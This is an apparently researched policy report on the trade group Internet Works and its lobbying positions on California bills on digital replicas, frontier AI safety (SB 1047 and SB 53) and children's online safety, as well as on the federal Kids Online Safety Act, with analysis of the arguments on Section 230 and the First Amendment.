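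The March version, as summarized in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1142 (Becker)* (2026), gave large platforms 48 hours to review a report of an unlawful digital replica and remove the replica if it violated the act. Large platforms were those with more than two million users a month, including social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services. Platforms with their own replica-making tools also had to let people withdraw their likeness and delete replicas that others had made of them. Public prosecutors could seek up to $50,000 for each day an AI tool was available in violation of the act.

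The 48-hour rule is probably why a group of mid-sized platforms cared. A site like Reddit or Pinterest would have had to judge replicas made with another company's software, even if it offered no such tool itself.

Internet Works signed as "oppose unless amended", a position that an organization gives up if legislators make the changes it wants. The signatories sent a nearly identical letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 14 April. They opposed the new duties but said they did not object to clarifying that existing laws on defamation, false advertising and emotional distress apply to digital replicas.

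The signatories argued first that the government generally cannot force a company to remove speech before a court has found it unlawful. Under SB 1142, a private complaint would start a time limit for the platform to decide whether a video was an illegal impersonation or a parody. Because platforms risked penalties for wrongly keeping a video but very little for wrongly deleting one, the signatories expected them to remove videos before checking whether they were illegal, at the expense of satire and news reporting.

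The argument about incentives is strong, but the constitutional claim is weaker than CCIA and its co-signatories made it sound. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, on request and without a court order. Political parody is much harder to judge than such images, so a rule that works for them may still be a bad one for replicas in general. The signatories also contradicted themselves on AB 2655, California's law on election deepfakes. They listed it among the "strong protections" that made SB 1142 unnecessary, then cited a federal court's decision against it as proof that SB 1142 was vulnerable.

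Second, the signatories argued that Section 230 protects a platform's decisions about whether to remove what users post, so a state cannot punish those decisions. They acknowledged that the bill disclaimed any liability that Section 230 prohibits, but still thought it risked preemption. Throughout this argument they described the replicas as "user-generated", which is accurate for a deepfake that someone makes elsewhere and uploads, but doubtful for one that the platform's own AI generates at a user's request. Bouck involves the same dispute over authorship.

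Finally, they wanted liability to fall on people who knowingly or intentionally misuse someone's likeness. They opposed "tying liability to a product or service that allowed the media to be generated" and warned that the bill might put AI developers and deployers (companies that build other firms' models into their products) in an untenable position. Limiting liability in this way would go further than Section 230, because it would protect an AI company even if a court decided that the company had helped to create the image.

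Part of what they asked for was already in the bill. Its extra damages, at least $5,000 for a knowing or reckless violation, applied only to distributors who actually knew that the content included a replica and who had either been found liable for defamation by a court or broken an impersonation law. The duties on platforms had no such limit. The harder problem for the signatories is that the person who acts knowingly may be anonymous, abroad or one of thousands. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days around the start of 2026, and The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. Victims could hardly sue every user who asked for one, but xAI could change the tool for all users at once.

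The bill's sponsor, the Transparency Coalition, argued that current law does not account for the particular harm of defamation by digital replica, including humiliation and distress that cause no financial loss. It said large platforms should give people more control over their likenesses because the platforms now build replica tools into their services, and it called the bill's requirements "reasonable and technically feasible".

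In *SB 1142 (Becker)* (2026), the Judiciary Committee's staff agreed that the bill could restrict lawful speech. Becker accepted amendments that removed the 48-hour rule for private complaints and instead gave platforms 48 hours to act after receiving a court order. The reporting duty would apply only to platforms whose own AI tools could make replicas of other people, not to sites that only hosted them. The staff rejected the Section 230 argument because they did not think that content from a platform's own AI tool came from "another" provider, though they noted that no court had specifically addressed the issue.

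That April analysis still listed Internet Works as an opponent, along with Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group. No later document found for this report shows whether the amendments satisfied Internet Works. The bill passed its first two committees 7–0 and 12–0, then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1142*. It went no further before the session ended.

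A separate bill, SB 1111, became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explained that it adds digital replicas to California's existing right of publicity, which lets people sue over the commercial use of their likeness. The first version of SB 1142, reproduced by CalMatters, contained a similar change. The letter's signatories had said they could accept a clarification of this kind, so the outcome was close to what they wanted, though nothing shows that the letter caused it.

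### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 came two years before SB 1142 and dealt with catastrophes rather than fake images of individuals. It applied to developers of "covered models", which the June 2024 version defined as AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

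Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or serious crimes the AI committed autonomously, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The final version added yearly outside audits from 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

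The state attorney general would have enforced these duties. In the June version, penalties were up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Courts could also award damages to people harmed or order a shutdown, but only after harm had occurred or when it was imminent. If a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability, a court could hold the companies behind it liable.

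The bill also made the original developer responsible for some changes that customers made. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on its own data, became a developer itself only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At the price implied by the bill's main threshold, that much computing would cost about $30 million. A marketplace that adapted a model to write product descriptions would use far less. The committee's staff doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of models fine-tuned below that limit. They cited estimates that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI said that about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth of that amount, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

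Writing for a coalition of trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce centered its opposition on developers' liability for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses of their models. "Ultimately, liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm," it wrote. Internet Works endorsed almost the same principle in the SB 1142 letter. The principle is harder to defend for a biological weapon than for a defamatory video, because damages from one user cannot compensate for mass casualties and the developer may be the only party able to prevent them. The committee partly addressed the objection by exempting modified copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement.

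The amended bill excluded harms from information that a model produced if that information was already publicly accessible. The committee's staff called this exemption imperfect because it would in effect give advanced AI some of the protections that Section 230 gives the internet. Wiener agreed to keep working on the exemption.

Other opponents had broader complaints. SIIA published a coalition letter in May that called AI safety a matter for the federal government. Chamber of Progress told the Assembly committee that the bill would entrench the largest AI developers, much as Internet Works has argued about rules for platforms. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) argued that the bill's basic fault was that it regulated model development, and that amendments could not fix this. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August,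 and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 votes to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were.

### Did Internet Works oppose it?

Internet Works reportedly opposed SB 1047, but the origin of that report is unclear and no document found for this account confirms it. The Assembly committee's June analysis lists 19 opponents and two organizations that would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it, and Internet Works is in neither group. It is also absent from the California Chamber of Commerce's veto letter of 6 September and from the eight signatories named in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

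These absences do not rule out late opposition, since the June list also omits NetChoice, which signed the August veto letter. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged Assembly members to vote no in August on behalf of the chamber and "above organizations", which its text does not name. A late registration would most likely appear in the Senate floor analyses of 28 August or 10 October 2024, since such documents usually list the organizations for and against a bill.

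Internet Works was active in Sacramento at the time and could have registered a position on SB 1047. According to CalMatters, its lobbyist Austin Heyworth testified on two other bills in April and July 2024, the second before the same Assembly committee that had handled SB 1047 two weeks earlier. But the coalition had less at stake than the AI developers, because none of its identified members is known to have trained a model on the scale the bill covered. Its members probably worried instead that developers might respond by charging more for their models or no longer releasing them openly.

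The report may have arisen by mistake. All four organizations that joined Internet Works in the SB 1142 letter are on the June 2024 list of opponents, so someone could have assumed that the five had also worked together on the earlier bill, though this is only a guess. Opposition would fit the principle Internet Works later endorsed, but the present evidence is not enough to state it as fact.

The same caution applies to SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Legislators dropped its requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also excluded AI models below the computing threshold, which made the law even less relevant to companies that only add AI features. No document found for this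 report shows whether Internet Works took a position on SB 53.

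## Child-safety and platform bills in Congress and the states

SB 1142 was one of many state bills that Internet Works fought after it became a formal association in 2024. Its chair, Laura Bisesto, told Axios that year that one of the main reasons for incorporating was that the internet was about to be "regulated by 50 different states instead of a single market". Florida bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms, while California now has a different rule for children under 16, so a company running one national website must sort its young users by state as well as by age.

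She claims that Section 230 should preempt many state bills that never mention it. A state law can conflict with federal law without referring to it, because the conflict depends on what the state law does. For example, a law that let people who receive threats online sue any site that failed to delete the threats would hold the site liable for a user's words. A law that makes a shop check a buyer's age is different, because it regulates a sale and not the publication of anything. Her claim is therefore strong against the first kind of law and weak against the second, and most of the child-safety bills on which Internet Works has a recorded position are closer to the second.

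### The Kids Online Safety Act

Members of Congress have introduced versions of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) since 2022. The current Congress has two stand-alone versions, S. 1748 in the Senate and H.R. 6484 in the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

The Senate version would create a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable care when designing features to prevent certain foreseeable harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. Suppose a 14-year-old looks at a diet post on a picture-sharing site, and the site then recommends more and more extreme ones. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a case if the company had been careless about how its software recommends such posts, but the site would not have to stop her from searching for them. Opponents argue that a cautious company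 will remove lawful posts about eating disorders altogether, including those by people describing their recovery.

The duty would apply to social networks, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use, whatever the size of the company. Only the requirement to publish yearly audited reports has a size threshold of 10 million monthly users in the United States, which Reddit and Pinterest far exceed.

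As introduced, the House version replaced the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms. It would also have overridden state laws on the same subject, which is close to the single market Bisesto asked for. Parts of it went into the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), a package of more than a dozen child-safety bills that the House passed 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026. *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum* (2026), from the law firm Brooks Pierce, called the package's path in the Senate uncertain. The Senate passed an earlier KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024 but has apparently not voted on KOSA or the KIDS Act since. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed them.

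Internet Works has lobbied on KOSA under two Congresses, but no statement or letter of its own for or against the bill has come to light. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Internet Works* includes the 2023 version among the bills that the group's hired lobbyists reported. Internet Works's own July 2026 report lists the KIDS Act and KOSA, with two digits of KOSA's bill number swapped. It also lists the App Store Accountability Act, which would require app stores to check their customers' ages and could spare app makers some of that work. The group also reported contacts with US trade officials about Brazil's new child-protection law for digital services. None of these entries gives a position.

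The companies have publicly disagreed about KOSA. Snap, a founder of Internet Works, endorsed the bill in January 2024, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, repeated the endorsement at a Senate hearing that month. At the same hearing, Jason Citron, who then ran Discord, declined to endorse it. An association whose members disagree may prefer to say nothing, though this is a guess. A company's membership in a trade group doesn't establish its view either. Snap belongs to NetChoice, which campaigns against KOSA, so Pinterest's membership in NetChoice is weak evidence of Pinterest's position.

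### AB 2076 and the sale of nitrous oxide

Positions are easier to find in California, where committee staff publish the names of each bill's supporters and opponents. One list shows Internet Works as "oppose unless amended" on AB 2076, a bill by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal about nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Teenagers inhale it to get high, and heavy use can cause nerve damage, paralysis and death. California already makes it a crime to sell the gas to a minor, but according to Lowenthal, nothing required online sellers to verify the buyer's age.

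AB 2076 would add nitrous oxide to the stricter of two tiers in a 2018 California law on products that minors may not buy. It would also forbid payment by gift card for everything in that tier. According to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *The Parent's Accountability and Child Protection Act* (2026), sellers of products in the stricter tier, such as guns and tobacco, must either see government identification or ship to an adult. Online sellers of products in the other tier, such as spray paint and fireworks, have more options, including accepting only ordinary credit cards.

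AB 2076 would also raise the penalties. Prosecutors can currently win up to $7,500 per violation. The bill would make $7,500 the fixed amount and let a judge increase it to as much as $250,000 if the seller had revenue above $25 million in the previous year and the judge found the increase necessary to deter further violations. Prosecutors could also recover their legal costs.

The bill's sponsor was the Children's Advocacy Institute, based at the University of San Diego's law school, and its supporters included police associations, trade unions and the state's paediatricians. The institute argued that a $7,500 penalty could not deter a company the size of Amazon, whose annual sales it put at $600 billion. It calculated that a penalty would have to be about $9 billion to burden Amazon as much as California's maximum littering fine burdens an average resident.

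Lowenthal's original version prohibited online marketplaces, but not other sellers, from selling any product on the 2018 law's lists. A manufacturer could still have sold a knife or a can of spray paint on its own website. Marketplaces would also have faced special penalties, which the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group, said could reach $1.5 million per violation. Internet Works, CCIA, TechNet and the California Retailers Association opposed that version outright. The Assembly's privacy committee removed the ban and the special penalties before approving the bill 12 to 2, and the four groups then softened their position.

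They still objected to the gift-card rule and wanted the bill to state explicitly that its penalties "apply uniformly to all retailers". Judiciary Committee staff thought the request about penalties came from a definition of "online marketplace" that legislators had left in by mistake, and Lowenthal agreed to delete the definition. He kept the gift-card rule. Supporters said children could otherwise use gift cards to get around age checks, and the staff expected the rule to survive a constitutional challenge. By the hearing of 7 April 2026, Internet Works had most of what it wanted. The bill's final outcome is unconfirmed.

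Internet Works could have made its own argument about the size thresholds. The deleted definition exempted marketplaces with revenue below $1 billion, which would have helped the smallest ones but not Etsy or eBay. Under the amended bill, a $250,000 penalty is 1 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $25 million threshold and about 0.00004 percent of Amazon's sales. A judge could take this difference into account, but a mid-sized company would reasonably worry that a judge might not. The staff's account does not mention Internet Works raising this point. Internet Works' recorded requests were identical to those of the state's retailers and of CCIA, whose members include Amazon. They concern fairness between marketplaces and other shops, an issue on which Etsy and Amazon have the same interest.

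### AB 1709 and accounts for children under 16

A second Lowenthal bill mattered much more for social networks. In its April 2026 form, AB 1709 barred children under 16 from having accounts on platforms with "addictive feeds", roughly those that use information about the user to choose posts. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Covered platforms* (2026) lists "Internet.works" as an opponent. NetChoice, CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, but so did the state's ACLU, EFF and the Trevor Project, a charity for LGBTQ+ young people.

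The bill exempted platforms limited to commercial transactions, customer reviews or cloud storage, so it posed little risk to Internet Works members such as Etsy, Yelp and Dropbox. It did not exempt two other members, Reddit and Pinterest, which recommend posts to their users, and it set no minimum revenue or number of users for the platforms it covered. Public prosecutors could seek up to $25,000 for each affected child if a platform had been negligent, and up to $50,000 if it had broken the law intentionally. A site that negligently let 1,000 fifteen-year-olds keep their accounts could therefore owe $25 million, a small sum for Meta but possibly enough to put a smaller company out of business.

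Internet Works may have said that, but its reasons are not on the public record. The four larger trade groups wrote a joint letter without it, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length. They argued that the bill violated the First Amendment, that teenagers would evade it, and that those who did leave the big platforms would move to sites that invest less in safety. An association of smaller sites would have found that last argument awkward to sign, but nothing shows that this is why Internet Works did not sign.

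Committee staff thought the bill had a good chance of surviving a court challenge because it regulated how platforms present posts rather than their content, and a federal appeals court had recently refused to block a similar Florida law. They also disagreed that the bill would cut teenagers off from information, since teenagers could still read public pages without an account. They conceded that some isolated teenagers would lose a community of friends.

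For age checks, AB 1709 relied on another California law, which takes effect in 2027. A parent who sets up a child's phone will be able to enter the child's age, and the operating system will then send each app the user's age bracket. That should cost a site much less than collecting and checking identity documents itself, which also creates a store of data that thieves could steal. Without this system, age checks could have been a mid-sized company's strongest objection to the bill.

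Legislators amended the bill over the summer to let a platform keep a teenager's account if it removed the addictive features. EFF argued that the bill still banned under-16s from social media and threatened everyone's privacy. Common Sense Media (2026), a co-sponsor, announced that the Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to none on 31 August. It became law on 10 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026). No document shows whether the amendments changed Internet Works' position.

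### Where Internet Works is missing: SB 771 and SB 1119

Bisesto's preemption argument would have fit SB 771, a 2025 bill that applied to social media companies with annual revenue above $100 million. If a company aided a violation of California's civil rights laws, such as those against violent threats and intimidation, a court could impose a penalty of up to $1 million, or $2 million if the company should have known that the victim was a minor. Under the bill, using an algorithm to pass on a post could also count as the platform's own act, much as the Third Circuit had reasoned in the TikTok case.

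Internet Works took no registered position on SB 771. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Personal rights* (2025) names only the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet as opponents in June. By September the opposition had grown to dozens of organizations, many of them Palestinian-rights and Muslim groups, but the list in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Personal rights* (2025) still does not include Internet Works. The bill's revenue threshold cannot explain this, since Reddit and Pinterest both exceed it. Internet Works was also active in Sacramento, where its lobbyist testified on another bill a week after the June hearing. Perhaps it left opposing the bill to the three larger groups, which argued that Section 230 probably preempted it. They cited Twitter v. Taamneh, a poor choice because, as the privacy committee's staff pointed out, the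 Supreme Court did not address Section 230 in that case. The Assembly passed the bill by 51 votes to 2, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

The association's absence from SB 1119 is less surprising. That 2026 bill concerns companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a friend or romantic partner. Companies offering them would have to check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, and would have to pay for independent safety audits. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists seven organizations, including CCIA and TechNet, as "oppose unless amended" in June, and only the American Innovators Network as opposed outright. The network warned that large companies could afford scarce auditors while "Little Tech" could not, which is the argument Internet Works usually makes about platforms.

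Few known members of Internet Works sell companion chatbots, and California's definition of the term excludes chatbots used only for customer service. A separate bill, AB 1609, dealt with customer-service chatbots, which shopping and travel sites use. CalMatters lists Internet Works as "against" the bill.

### Other testimony and other states

CalMatters tracks the group on 14 California bills and gives at least ten of them the same label. The label is less precise than the committee lists because it also covers AB 2076 and SB 1142, on which Internet Works offered to drop its opposition in return for changes. Some of the other bills relate closely to members' businesses. SB 1390, for example, concerned background checks on dating services, and Grindr had joined the association a few months earlier.

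Austin Heyworth, the group's California lobbyist, also testified on AB 56 on 1 July 2025. The bill required social media platforms to display warnings about harm to young people's mental health when a user arrives and after long use, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Social media* (2025). Opponents quoted in a California Legislature analysis objected that platforms would have to check every user's age to avoid showing the warning to adults. TechNet (2025) led a letter against the bill a week after the hearing. Heyworth probably opposed it too, but the available record of his testimony does not include his position. AB 56 became law that October, and platforms must display the warnings from 2027. Heyworth had testified in April 2024 on SB 1228, a failed bill that would have required large platforms to seek to verify the identity of influential users.

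Outside California, the only known sign of state lobbying by Internet Works is in Virginia, where it registered a lobbyist, David Barmore, on 3 January 2026. His VPAP entry lists platform liability, content moderation, privacy and AI, but no particular bill. No letter or testimony from Internet Works to any other state's legislature was found. It may still have been active elsewhere, since many states do not publish lists of supporters and opponents as detailed as California's.
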